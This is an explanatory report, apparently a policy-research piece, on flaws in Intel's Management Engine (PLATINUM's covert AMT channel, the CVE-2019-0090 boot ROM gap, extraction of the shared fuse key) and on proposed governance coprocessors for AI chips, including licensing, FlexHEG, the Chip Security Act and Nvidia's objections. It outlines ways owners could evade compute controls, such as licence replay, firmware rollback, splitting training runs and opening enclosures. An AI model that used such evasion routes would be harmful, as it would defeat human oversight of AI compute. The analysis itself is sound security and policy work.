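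An earlier version of PLATINUM's file-transfer tool used ordinary network connections. For the new version, the group kept nearly the same protocol, added error detection, and replaced the usual network commands with equivalents from the AMT developer kit. This probably took little work, since Intel had already built the difficult part.

AMT had to be provisioned on the victim's computer, and PLATINUM had to know the password. Microsoft could not tell how the group managed this. It may have stolen the password from a company that already used AMT, or it may have provisioned AMT itself from within Windows, which required administrator rights but would have let it choose the password. AMT set up this way doesn't let a remote user control the screen and keyboard, but it does allow SOL. In both cases PLATINUM had administrator rights on the computer before it misused AMT.

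AMT therefore helped PLATINUM hide but did not help it break into computers. Critics were right that AMT traffic could pass a computer's own firewall unseen. Their greater fear was hostile code inside the ME, but PLATINUM's tool used none.

The known harm was small. Microsoft found the tool on only a handful of computers, all belonging to organisations in Southeast Asia, and knew of no earlier malware that had used SOL this way. The concealment was incomplete because part of the operation still took place in Windows. Microsoft said its Defender product could distinguish PLATINUM's use of SOL from a technician's, but it was also advertising the product and did not give an error rate.

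### A gap in the boot ROM's protection

On 5 March 2020, Positive Technologies announced that most Intel chipsets from the previous five years had a flaw in the ME's boot ROM that no firmware update could fully repair. Intel had already disclosed the flaw, CVE-2019-0090, in an advisory of 14 May 2019 and scored it 7.1 out of 10 for severity (Intel 2019). An unnamed Intel partner had found it first, and Positive Technologies reported it later.

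The ME shares the chipset with other small controllers, and some of these can read and write its private memory directly. A circuit called the IOMMU decides which controllers may do so and which parts of the memory they can reach. On the affected chips, the IOMMU starts too late:

1. The ME powers on, resets or wakes from a low-power state. The IOMMU is off.
2. The boot ROM starts and sets up page tables in the private memory. The ME's processor uses these tables to find its code and data.
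3. The boot ROM turns the IOMMU on. According to Intel, several hundred microseconds have passed since the reset.

A controller that writes to the memory between the second and third steps can change the page tables and make the ME run an attacker's code. The attacker then has control before the boot ROM has blocked access to the chip's secrets. The researchers told The Register that they had found the mistake "by simply reading the documentation" (*'Unfixable' boot ROM security flaw in millions of Intel chips*, 2020).

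For their demonstration, the researchers used a computer with an ME 12 chipset that lacked the manufacturer's final security settings. Such a computer reads the fingerprint of the manufacturer's key from the flash chip instead of from permanent fuses, so they could substitute their own key and install their own firmware on the Integrated Sensor Hub, a controller for the computer's sensors. They then reset the ME, or waited for it to wake, and had the sensor hub write to the ME's memory during the gap.

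Intel pointed out that the attack had worked only under limited conditions, but its own list of possible attacks includes one that would not need an unfinished computer. An attacker could exploit a flaw in the sensor hub's genuine firmware, just as Ermolov and Goryachy had exploited a flaw in BUP.

### What Intel could repair

The boot ROM and the IOMMU's initial state are fixed in the silicon, so Intel could close the gap completely only in new chips. The IOMMU is on by default from the Ice Lake and Comet Lake generations onward. The gap remains in PCs with ME 11 or 12 (the Skylake to Coffee Lake generations), in the low-power Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake chips, and in many servers of the same period. Intel did not check ME versions 3 to 10 because it no longer supported them.

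Intel gave owners of the affected chips a workaround. On ME 12 chipsets, the updated firmware blocks the other controllers' access just before the ME resets or enters its low-power state, and restores it once the IOMMU is on. The firmware has to block access in advance because it isn't running during the gap.

Ermolov told TechTarget that Intel had blocked the route through the sensor hub, but his company said that firmware updates could not close every route. In June 2020, Intel revised its white paper to include CVE-2020-0566, a flaw that affected Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake. Someone with physical access to an affected machine could use a USB debugging connection to reach the ME's memory during the same gap. Intel's new firmware turns off that connection once the manufacturer has applied the final settings.

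A downgrade attack can also remove the workaround on ME 11 chipsets, which lack hardware anti-rollback.

### How Intel's account of the risk differed

Ermolov told The Register that "utter chaos will reign" once attackers extract a key shared by a whole generation of chipsets. He predicted that they would forge hardware identities, copy protected films and decrypt hard disks. Intel said in a statement, which Lilly added to *This Intel CPU Security Flaw Is Impossible To Fix*, that an attacker would need specialised hardware and physical access.

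Positive Technologies' *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders* disputes that physical access is always necessary. It says an intruder could sometimes steal the key remotely, either by already having local access to the computer or by exploiting a manufacturer's remote updates for the sensor hub. This is plausible, since an attacker can install malicious firmware on the sensor hub without touching the machine. But the demonstration Intel describes relied on an unfinished computer, so it doesn't show how often a remote attack would work on the computers people buy.

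Intel's advice to keep physical possession of the computer helps an owner guard against thieves, but it doesn't help a film studio that relies on the ME to prevent copying, because the studio needs protection from the owner. Positive Technologies gave the example of people attacking their own computers to copy protected content.

The two companies disagreed less about what a successful attack would do. Intel's white paper says an attacker might load their own ME firmware, get past Boot Guard, expose everything the firmware TPM protects and read company secrets stored by AMT. It also says content providers could no longer trust protected video on the machine, "with no recovery".

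The most serious consequence is that Intel cannot securely restore trust in an engine once an attacker controls its boot ROM, as Intel accepts. When Intel replaced the engines' identity keys after the BUP flaw, it relied on secrets that the boot ROM calculates, and an attacker who controls the boot ROM can calculate them too.

Intel also says in the white paper that VT-d, if the computer's software configures it properly, stops a compromised ME from reading all of the computer's memory. This supports Skochinsky and Corna against Rutkowska in the old dispute about the ME's memory access, but owners still have to rely on Intel's description of its own hardware.

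Ermolov complained in Dark Reading's *Physical Flaws* that Intel had not published enough for companies to judge their risk. Intel published the white paper on 14 April 2020, less than six weeks after Positive Technologies' announcement, and said in it that most of the technical information had been public since its engineers' conference talk in August 2019.

### Did anyone extract the shared key?

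Intel encrypts each chip's unique secrets with a Fuse Encryption Key before programming them into the chip's fuses. All chips of the same family share that key. Ermolov said in 2020 that extracting it was "only a matter of time".

He was right about the key, but researchers got it another way. Positive Technologies' later article *Last barrier destroyed* says its team had used CVE-2019-0090 to copy the boot ROM of a Cannon Lake machine. Timing made an attack on the fuse secrets through that flaw unreliable, so the team did not produce a working one. It then found an easier flaw, CVE-2021-0146, in Apollo Lake chips. The researchers could briefly disturb the chip's voltage to disrupt the circuit that controls debugging and obtain the encrypted secrets.

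The researchers still needed the shared key to decrypt them. The ME keeps this key in a hardware store that lets the firmware use keys without reading them. But Intel had put the key in one of the store's less protected slots. Code running in the ME could overwrite part of a key from such a slot and work out the rest by comparing the results of encrypting known data. The researchers recovered the shared key on both Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake.

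Intel had said in its white paper that it could not use a protected slot, because the ME's firmware needs to read one of the secrets that the key decrypts. Positive Technologies replied that the encryption hardware also lets firmware read secrets decrypted with a protected key, so Intel could have protected the key without losing anything. If Positive Technologies is right, one wrong setting exposed every chip in those families to part of the attack.

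To complete the attack, an attacker who has the shared key also needs the secrets from a particular chip, and has to get these from each machine separately. Ermolov's prediction of chaos therefore overstated how easily the attack would spread. But the damage to a single machine is permanent. Someone with both the shared key and the chip's secrets can calculate the ME's keys for every later firmware version, so no update will lock them out.

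According to the researchers, newer chips still had the weak key slot, though an attacker would need a new way to run code in the ME to exploit it. The older chips are no longer in production, but many remain in use in embedded systems.

The same article alleges a backdoor. The boot ROM can start a debugging module called IDLM without first erasing the fuse secrets. Positive Technologies calls this "a real backdoor" because Intel's engineers could use it to extract a machine's secrets and decrypt data protected by the firmware TPM. Most owners know nothing about this capability. However, the researchers had never seen a copy of the module, thought Intel used it to investigate hardware failures, and reported no case of Intel using it on a customer's computer. Their argument is still better than most behind earlier backdoor accusations because it identifies a specific way in.

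### Intel's count of its own flaws

Intel's May 2019 advisory listed 13 flaws, including the boot ROM flaw, which got most of the attention. Intel gave the highest severity score, 9.0, to CVE-2019-0153, a buffer overflow in ME 12 that an attacker could exploit over the network without logging in. Intel considered the attack difficult to carry out. Its own employees had found CVE-2019-0153 and ten of the other flaws. Firmware version 12.0.35 fixed CVE-2019-0153.

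This flaw was closer than the boot ROM flaw to what EFF had feared in 2017. Intel described it in one sentence, so outsiders could learn little about how an attack would have worked or whether anyone had tried one.

Intel has since presented its security record as an advantage over AMD. In its 2026 platform security report, Intel gives these figures for flaws disclosed from 2023 to 2025 in the firmware of each company's root of trust. The figures for Intel combine the ME and its server equivalent, and those for AMD cover the AMD Secure Processor.

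| | Intel | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the company | 12 | 72 |
| Found by outsiders | 0 | 13 |
| Total | 12 | 85 |

Intel did this count itself, using public advisories. The chart gives no figure for Intel flaws that outsiders discovered, so the zero here is calculated from the other two numbers. By this count, AMD disclosed about seven times as many flaws as Intel.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. AMD's processor has more jobs, as Intel acknowledges in its report, so it probably has more code that could contain mistakes. Most of the gap also comes from flaws the companies found themselves, and a company that searches harder or discloses more will report more of them. Intel notes that 2023 was the first full year in which AMD published the flaws it had found internally.

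Flaws discovered by outsiders are a somewhat better measure, because neither company controls how hard outsiders look. Outsiders found thirteen flaws in the other company's product and none in the ME, which favours Intel. But they could also have found none because fewer of them were studying the ME, or because Intel had made it harder to study.

The ME seems to have improved. Intel disclosed 12 flaws in three years, after listing 13 in a single advisory in 2019, but the older advisory also covered AMT and supporting software that the new count may leave out. If the number of flaws did fall, the newer protections that Gehler and colleagues describe would help explain it. The count does not reflect how severe the flaws were or whether attackers used any of them.

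### Why attacks on the engine would be hard to find

The public record contains many more flaws in the ME than attacks on it. CISA lists the AMT login flaw among those that attackers have exploited, but has published no details of any attack. Microsoft's report on PLATINUM describes real victims, but PLATINUM did not exploit a flaw. Positive Technologies and Intel describe CVE-2019-0090 being used only by researchers in a laboratory.

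This is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for ordinary software. Positive Technologies says the theft of a chipset key is impossible to detect. The owner still has the key, and the computer works as before. Antivirus software on the main processor cannot inspect the ME's private memory, and an attacker who controls the ME can falsify the start-up measurements that a company would use to check the machine.

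Microsoft discovered PLATINUM's channel because it found the group's file-transfer tool. An attacker working entirely inside the ME might leave no such tool, so the known cases are likely to be those in which attackers also left something in the operating system.

Another, simpler explanation for the small number of known attacks is that most attackers don't need the ME. Someone with administrator rights in Windows can already read the user's files. To break into the engine as well, they would have to find a way to write to the flash chip and adapt the attack to the firmware version. PLATINUM had the means to try. Axios says the group's earlier malware used four previously unknown flaws, and Microsoft says the group used advanced techniques even when simpler ones would have worked. Yet on the computers Microsoft examined, PLATINUM used a documented feature of AMT.

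That explanation holds only when attackers can get what they want from the operating system. The ME keeps the keys to protected films away from both the operating system and the owner, so anyone who wants those keys has a reason to attack the ME itself. An owner can do so at home, with unlimited time and physical access.

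## Governance coprocessors proposed for AI chips

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a governance coprocessor for AI chips and mentions the ME as a related processor, though a "closed-source and obfuscated" one. The proposed coprocessor is meant to be open to inspection, but it would still resemble the ME in being a small processor that watches over a much larger one.

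### What the coprocessor would do

The proposals concern the data-centre chips, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), that train and run large AI models. Governments can track these chips more easily than the software because developers need very large numbers of them and few companies can make them. Proponents want a coprocessor to verify a chip's location, report on its use, require a renewable licence and limit the size of clusters.

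The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but a buyer in a third country can resell them there. Location verification addresses this smuggling. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a method that Brass and Aarne proposed in 2024. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip answers using a cryptographic key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies after a time t is at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can make it seem nearer only by copying the key to a machine close to the server.

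Reporting on use addresses distrust between governments, or between a government and a developer. Two states might agree to limit the computation used to train a model, but refuse to let each other's inspectors into their data centres for fear of losing secrets. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the chip instead sign a statement that a model took less than a given number of operations to train, without revealing anything else about the model.

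A renewable licence makes a stolen or smuggled chip useless once the licence runs out. A regulator could also halt training in an emergency by issuing no new licences.

Limits on clusters address the training of very large models, which requires many chips to exchange data quickly. Under a rule called Fixed Set, a chip could use its high-speed links only with an approved group of other chips. Someone who bought chips in small batches could not combine them into one large machine.

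Location verification and usage reporting produce evidence, and someone else decides how to act on it. Licences and cluster limits directly restrict how the owner can use the chip. A licence is also a slow kill switch, because an authority can disable the chip without touching it by declining to renew the licence.

### The processors already in Nvidia's chips

Nvidia's data-centre chips already contain several privileged processors that run signed firmware. The most important ones in the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and in the later Blackwell generation are these:

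- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware that starts the others. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP authenticates a piece of firmware called FMC, which then loads the software for the next processor.
- The GPU System Processor (GSP) runs the chip on behalf of the main computer. RISC-V International, the body behind the open instruction set that the GSP uses, says that it has "full access to everything in the GPU".
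- SEC2 is a security microcontroller. An answer on Nvidia's developer forum, under the question *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, puts it last in the H100's chain of trust, after the FSP and the GSP.

The FSP resembles the ME more than the other two do. It has its own boot ROM, runs independently of the main processor and starts as soon as the GPU has power. By the time the operating system loads the NVIDIA driver, the FSP has finished its secure boot and is waiting for commands. NVIDIA (2026) describes the same role for the FSP in the source code of a Linux driver.

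The GSP has the kind of access that worries people about the ME. The driver used to set the GPU's control registers itself, but now it sends the GSP general commands and the GSP sets the registers. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that each Nvidia GPU has 10 to 40 cores of this type for management tasks.

Some H100 boards also have an external chip that checks the GPU's firmware before the GPU can start. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, quotes Nvidia's product brief for one H100 model, which lists code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation among this chip's functions. ME 11 chipsets lacked rollback protection, which defends against downgrade attacks.

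The H100 also has counters that measure its arithmetic operations, memory accesses, power use and the traffic on its links, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which cites the research organisation RAND. A designer could add logic that compares these counts with a maximum set by a licence.

An H100 owner already depends on closed processors and Nvidia's signatures. A governance coprocessor would add rules about what the owner may compute and give an outside authority a say in them. It would also have to resist tampering by an owner with a laboratory and plenty of time.

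### The security module

The best-known early design comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The design would put a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless it had valid, up-to-date firmware and software and, where the rules required one, a current operating licence for that particular chip.

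The forced updates are partly a security measure. Many owners never installed Intel's fix for the AMT login flaw, and some never received it. Under the CNAS design, they would have had to install a fix to keep using the chip. But whoever issues the updates could also use them to impose new restrictions. CNAS presents this as an advantage because a government could implement a change in export rules with a software update.

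CNAS says its scheme needs no secret monitoring or "back doors". The user would make a claim about a computation, such as how much computing power or what data it used, and the chip would supply evidence that another party could check. The scheme would not be entirely voluntary, because CNAS also suggests withholding the licence from a user who refuses a legally required check.

The report estimated that leading chip companies could build adequate protection in 18 months to four years. It acknowledged that commercial versions of the technology are not usually designed to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. It therefore proposed to start with licences delivered by firmware, then make tampering visible to inspectors, and only later try to make the chips tamper-proof. Governments would also need a register of who owned the chips.

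CNAS adds that governments don't have to use the features as soon as chips have them. Having them already installed would save time in an emergency, since designing new chips takes years. But buyers would get chips that could later be locked before anyone had settled the conditions for locking them.

In a second report that December, CNAS (2024) cited Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in iPhones and MacBooks, as a reliable component that prioritises the customer's security and privacy. The comparison is only partly fair. Most iPhone owners want the Secure Enclave to work because it protects their data from thieves, whereas a licence module on an AI chip is meant to restrict owners who want to defeat it.

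### Offline licensing by firmware

Petrie worked out how a regulator might license chips without waiting for new hardware. His design needs only firmware, and the chip never has to contact the regulator itself. The licence cycle runs as follows:

1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number. The regulator may also ask for the owner's name, the chip's location and its purpose.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. The chip's manufacturer can distribute the file from its existing servers.
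3. When the chip starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware. The firmware then looks for a stored licence and checks the regulator's signature on it, the chip's identity number and the allowance. The licence number must be higher than any the chip has already used.
4. If no licence passes these checks, the chip reports an error and refuses to compute.
5. If one passes, the chip permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to its meter.
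6. The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at two billion cycles a second would use them up in just under six days. Turning the chip off forfeits the rest of the allowance, because saving it would require secure, rewritable memory.

The record of used licences is a tighter constraint. If it were stored in ordinary flash memory, an owner could restore an old copy and reuse a licence. Petrie would rather store it in the chip's fuses, which can only change in one direction, but he guesses that only tens or hundreds of unused bits remain there. If each licence uses one bit and the chip is meant to run for five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days with 100 bits, or six months with 10. A regulator who stopped issuing licences in an emergency might then wait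 half a year for some chips to halt, or longer if their owners had saved up licences.

In this scheme, the regulator signs licences with one key and the manufacturer signs firmware with another. Petrie thinks the manufacturer should not decide on licences because it has a conflict of interest. However, the manufacturer could still bypass the regulator. The chip recognises the regulator by a public key stored in the firmware, so the manufacturer could sign a new version with a different key in it, or with no licence check at all. Petrie acknowledges that anyone who stole the manufacturer's key or bribed the right employee could do the same. He suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, but this would not protect the firmware.

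Petrie lists eight kinds of attack. He has good answers to some, such as tying each licence to one chip so that an owner cannot copy it to thousands, but only partial answers to others. He says that tampering with the wires that feed the meter is difficult to prevent in general, and that the defence against disabling the halt would depend on how the manufacturer built the halt.

Old firmware is another weakness. Rollback protection rejects firmware older than a minimum version, but that minimum changes only when someone updates the chip. An owner who doesn't install the fix for a flawed version can therefore keep exploiting that version indefinitely. Petrie proposes testing each release thoroughly and requiring owners to prove by attestation that their chips now reject the flawed version.

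In his April 2024 paper, he hoped that firmware licensing could reach both new and already sold chips within a year. That has not happened. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (May 2026) says of offline licensing and Fixed Set that "these mechanisms do not exist on current hardware". It adds that nobody can add them to chips that don't already have certain firmware, so many chips now in use would escape the rules for the rest of their useful lives.

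### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. David Dalrymple (davidad) had the original idea, and *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set out early uses for it, including licences for large computations. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency then commissioned a three-part study, published in 2025. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) say that the design's most distinctive advantages would be in international governance.

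A FlexHEG has two main parts. The guarantee processor collects data about the AI chip's work and checks it against the rules. The secure enclosure surrounds the AI chip and the guarantee processor and detects attempts to open it. In the simplest version, an inspector can see that someone has broken in. A stronger version erases the chip's keys or destroys the chip, for instance by discharging capacitors through it or blowing large numbers of tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this destructive mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

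Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the guarantee processor, or a buffer that it controls, on the only path by which data and instructions reach the AI chip. They call this an interlock. The interlock could record or block anything that passed through it, and could encrypt anything leaving the enclosure so that only approved chips could read it. It would also work with an AI chip that the interlock's designers did not trust or fully understand.

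The quickest way to build an interlock would be to modify the network card, which carries traffic between servers and can be replaced by other companies. But on an H100, the connection to that card carries at most 128 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 on the fast links between GPUs and about 3,000 between the chip and its memory. An interlock on the network card could therefore monitor only part of the chip's work. It could also request data from the chip's memory, but Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker might fake the responses.

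#### Counting operations across a cluster

Petrie and Aarne explain in detail how the guarantee processors could measure the computation behind a model. Chips pass results back and forth, so adding up their totals counts some work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. B reports a total of 3,000. If A adds that to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations.

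To prevent this, each guarantee processor would keep a list with a separate count for every chip whose work had reached it, and would send the whole list along with the data. The receiver would compare that list with its own, keep the higher count for each chip, and add up the counts only at the end. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is little compared with the data such clusters already exchange.

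An owner could still stop a training run just below the limit and feed the half-trained model back in as if it were new data. Petrie and Aarne would hold back large amounts of incoming data for months unless an auditor vouches for it. They estimate that with a limit of 10²⁶ operations and a three-month delay, reaching 10²⁷ would take at least 30 months, so the delay would slow this kind of evasion but not prevent it.

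#### Who could change the rules

The guarantee processor would accept new firmware only if at least k of n named parties had signed it. With five states and a threshold of four, no single state could impose a rule on the others, but any two could block a new rule or a security fix. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different kinds of update, so that a small change to a permitted number might need fewer signatures than a new system. An update could also change who had to approve later updates.

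The owner might decline to install a stricter version of the firmware. To prevent this, each licence could specify a minimum firmware version, and the chip would stop working without a current licence. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring an update every three months. Licences and updates could arrive by any channel, so a data centre could stay off the internet.

All of this is optional. In another configuration, the owner keeps control of the rules and uses the guarantee processor only to prove things to others. Nobody could then switch the chip off remotely, though a government could still punish an owner who refused to provide proof.

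#### How the idea changed

Dalrymple originally wanted a chip that enforced its rules without reporting to anyone. The rules would prevent later updates from adding surveillance. He also co-wrote the 2025 overview, which judged key parts of this vision probably infeasible, at least in early versions. The designers would have to define "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a machine to recognise one in a proposed update. They would also have to write the detection code without a mistake, because no update could change it.

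In *flexHEG*, a talk on the design, Davidad is more hopeful about software. He points to a project by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which showed between 2013 and 2017 that programmers could write systems free of exploitable bugs. Even if the same methods worked for a guarantee processor, someone would still have to decide what its rules should forbid.

Few prototypes have been built to test FlexHEG. Petrie and Aarne mention one, which measures an AI chip's power use to infer what kind of work the chip is doing. It tests only one source of evidence from outside the chip, and is far from being an interlock that can enforce rules.

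### The powers compared

The table sets these designs beside the ME and the processors already in Nvidia's chips. For the proposals, it shows what their authors intend.

| Part | What it can read | What it can stop | Network needed? | Who signs its firmware | Who can change its rules | Can the owner inspect it or turn it off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management Engine | Network traffic and host memory, though outsiders dispute how much | The whole computer at start-up | No, except for remote management | Intel | Intel; PC makers choose some settings | Partly, by reverse engineering; the unsupported HAP bit halts most of it |
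| Nvidia's existing processors | Everything in the GPU | Unsigned firmware, and so the GPU's start-up | No | Nvidia | Nvidia | Firmware is mostly closed; the GPU needs it to start |
| CNAS security module | Firmware, software and licence; details of a computation when the user proves a claim | The whole chip | Not constantly, but licences need renewal | The manufacturer, as now | The manufacturer or a regulator | Outside testers would examine it; no off switch |
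| Petrie's offline licensing | Clock cycles, identity number and licence | All computation | No | The manufacturer; the regulator signs licences | The regulator through licences, the manufacturer through firmware | Independent auditors would review it; no off switch |
| FlexHEG | Possibly memory, instructions, network traffic and power use | Single computations, outgoing data or the whole chip | No | Any k of n agreed parties | Anyone from the owner alone to a group of states | Open design; whether the owner can turn off the rules depends on the configuration |

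Governance mechanisms that observe more of an owner's work do not always have more power to stop it. Offline licensing can stop all of the work but requires almost no information about it. A FlexHEG set up only for verification might examine every operation without blocking any. An owner worried about trade secrets would prefer offline licensing, while one worried about being cut off would prefer the FlexHEG.

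### What the designers require, and what they concede

Petrie and Aarne set 25 goals for a full FlexHEG. Among them are the following:

- The system contains no backdoors for surveillance or control and no deliberate flaws, and third parties can verify this.
- It resists both remote attacks and physical ones.
- False alarms are rare, since one could halt expensive work.
- It adds little to the cost of a data centre. They suggest 1 to 2 per cent in typical cases and 5 per cent if regulations require it.
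- It is ready for large-scale use by 2027.

To make the verification goal achievable, the proposal calls for publishing the design and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. It also suggests running three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and letting the majority decide, though it notes that this might make it easier for a single compromised processor to sabotage the chip's work.

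The 2027 goal conflicts with their own figures. They estimate that new AI chips with built-in guarantee hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier work, from when a manufacturer starts on the hardware. If a manufacturer had started when they wrote, in April 2025, the new chips would have displaced the older ones between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Add-on parts would be faster, and they think a separate project costing $10 million to $100 million could deploy some in two to four years if integration went smoothly.

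Their most serious concession is that "nation-state attackers can likely compromise the best current secure enclosures". When they wrote, only four devices on sale had the highest rating under the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken those four, but someone had broken an older IBM model. An enclosure for an AI chip would also have to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat.

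Whether this ruins the design depends on the cost of opening each enclosure, which Petrie and Aarne say is hard to estimate. A government that wants to hide a large training run would have to open thousands of enclosures, possibly with inspectors watching, so even imperfect enclosures might deter it. A smuggler, though, will pay to open an enclosure whenever that costs less than the chip is worth.

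Some of the other requirements conflict. Owners might fear that a group of states would cut off their chips, so Petrie and Aarne consider a permanent set of minimum rules under which a chip could always keep running, perhaps at reduced speed. Nobody could revoke these rules, but nobody could patch a flaw in them without the users' cooperation either.

A processor on the chip also cannot always determine what a computation is for. Petrie and colleagues give the example of an AI model that searches a computer system for vulnerabilities, where the computation looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. They accept that a worldwide system for controlling AI chips would have "significant potential for abuse", and their main safeguard is to require several major states to approve each rule. This requirement protects states from one another better than it protects companies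 or citizens from rules the states agree on.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that if governments relied on existing security components for AI governance, those components would become much bigger targets, and a successful attack could do much more harm. A component's clean record in ordinary use would therefore be weak evidence of how well it would hold up against a state whose AI programme it restricted.

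### Designs that spread or avoid the trust

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says the guarantee processor is a single point of failure but is easier to harden physically. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) tries to remove the single point of failure by spreading thousands of small security blocks through a future AI chip, each of which would check separately for an up-to-date authorisation. Defeating one processor would no longer be enough, but a stolen licence-signing key would satisfy every block at once unless each licence needed signatures from several parties. The blocks would also have to be built into the chip from the start.

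*Resourced Authority* (2026) applies offline licences to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. A local mechanism would meter the agent and stop it when its budget or time ran out, without contacting anyone. People elsewhere would decide whether the agent had done harm and whether to renew its licence. The paper treats control of the key that signs licences as governing authority, and the same is true of the older designs.

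*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device meant to avoid the need for a processor that both sides trust. The device would use splitters on a cluster's optical cables and record timestamped hashes of the traffic, which an inspector could later compare with the developer's account. The paper estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs producing 200 million tokens (fragments of text) a second would send out about 40 gigabytes a second. The parts exist, but the device is still a concept. Because it would monitor the cables without acting on the chips, it could help verify that a promise was kept but could not enforce a licence.

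Location verification requires much less hardware support than any of these. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) says that chip manufacturers could deliver it in a firmware update, using the identity keys already in modern AI chips. It is also the function closest to becoming a legal requirement in the United States, where a House committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026.

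## The dispute over tracking and disabling Nvidia's chips

The Chip Security Act is meant to reveal whether AI chips that American companies sell abroad have ended up in China. Neither the Senate bill of May 2025 nor the House text of June 2026 requires a kill switch, though news reports often say the Act would put one in every chip. One of the bill's sponsors had wanted something close to a kill switch.

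### What the bill first required

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in spring 2025 that he was planning a bill to have regulators write rules for tracking chips after export and for stopping chips from booting if they were not properly licensed. PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs* used the word "bricked", slang for made useless, in its headline. That described Foster's plan fairly, but the bill did not end up requiring the boot lock.

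The Republican senator Tom Cotton introduced the Senate version on 8 May 2025. A week later Foster and seven other House members introduced theirs, as Reuters reported in *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Cotton (2025), in *Chip Security Act*, gave the Commerce Department, which runs US export controls, 180 days from the bill's passage to do two things:

- Require every covered chip to have location verification before it leaves the country, using techniques that are already feasible.
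- Require licensed exporters to report promptly if they get credible information that a chip has moved, gone to a different user or been tampered with.

Commerce could also keep a register of where each exported chip was and who was using it.

The bill did not mandate a kill switch, although some reports said it did. It gave Commerce a year to study additional mechanisms, including ways to check what a chip is computing and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which would include disabling them. If Commerce found any of these mechanisms appropriate, it then had to require them within two years. Critics therefore had reason to worry about the study, because Commerce could have mandated a kill switch later without asking Congress again.

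*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft that prohibits any feature that could disable a chip without due process. Cotton's bill contains no such prohibition, so the paper probably describes a later draft.

### China's questions and Nvidia's answer

In summer 2025, China's cyberspace regulator questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. A Chinese industry association had made a similar charge against Intel the year before. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* suggests that the American bill had added to the concern. Nvidia was therefore under pressure from lawmakers in Washington to make its chips traceable, and from officials in Beijing who suspected that it had already given somebody secret access.

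David Reber, Nvidia's security chief, answered in August with a post on the company's blog titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He denied that the chips contained any of these and argued that nobody should add them.

Reber's main argument is that a hard-wired control is a single point of failure. An attacker who takes over a mechanism for disabling a chip remotely can disable the chip too. Nvidia's GPUs are in CT scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars as well as data centres, so the damage could be serious. Reber says good security uses several layers of protection so that no single flaw can bring down a system. He adds that a kill switch in the hardware would be a permanent flaw that users could not control.

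He also points out that when researchers discovered Spectre and Meltdown, two vulnerabilities in ordinary processors, governments and companies worked together to eliminate them. He thinks it would be perverse to add a vulnerability deliberately when the law requires companies to fix existing ones.

Some supporters of a GPU kill switch compare it to the features that let people find or erase a lost phone. Reber replies that those features are optional software that the user controls. He compares a hard-wired switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the parking brake, in case the dealer decides the owner should not be driving.

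Intel's experience supports parts of Reber's argument. The flaw in the ME's boot ROM showed how hard it is to repair a mistake in silicon, and Intel's anti-theft service locked a laptop remotely only if the owner had signed up for it, which is the distinction Reber draws. But his argument about single points of failure also applies to the chips Nvidia already sells. They run only firmware that Nvidia has signed, so anyone who stole the signing key could write firmware that disables the chips. Reber does not discuss this. A kill switch would add a second dangerous key, possibly held by an outside authority.

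The word "secret" also matters in his argument that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor, because Congress was debating its proposals in public. Openness would address a customer's fear of hidden access, but not the fear that Washington will use access everybody knows about.

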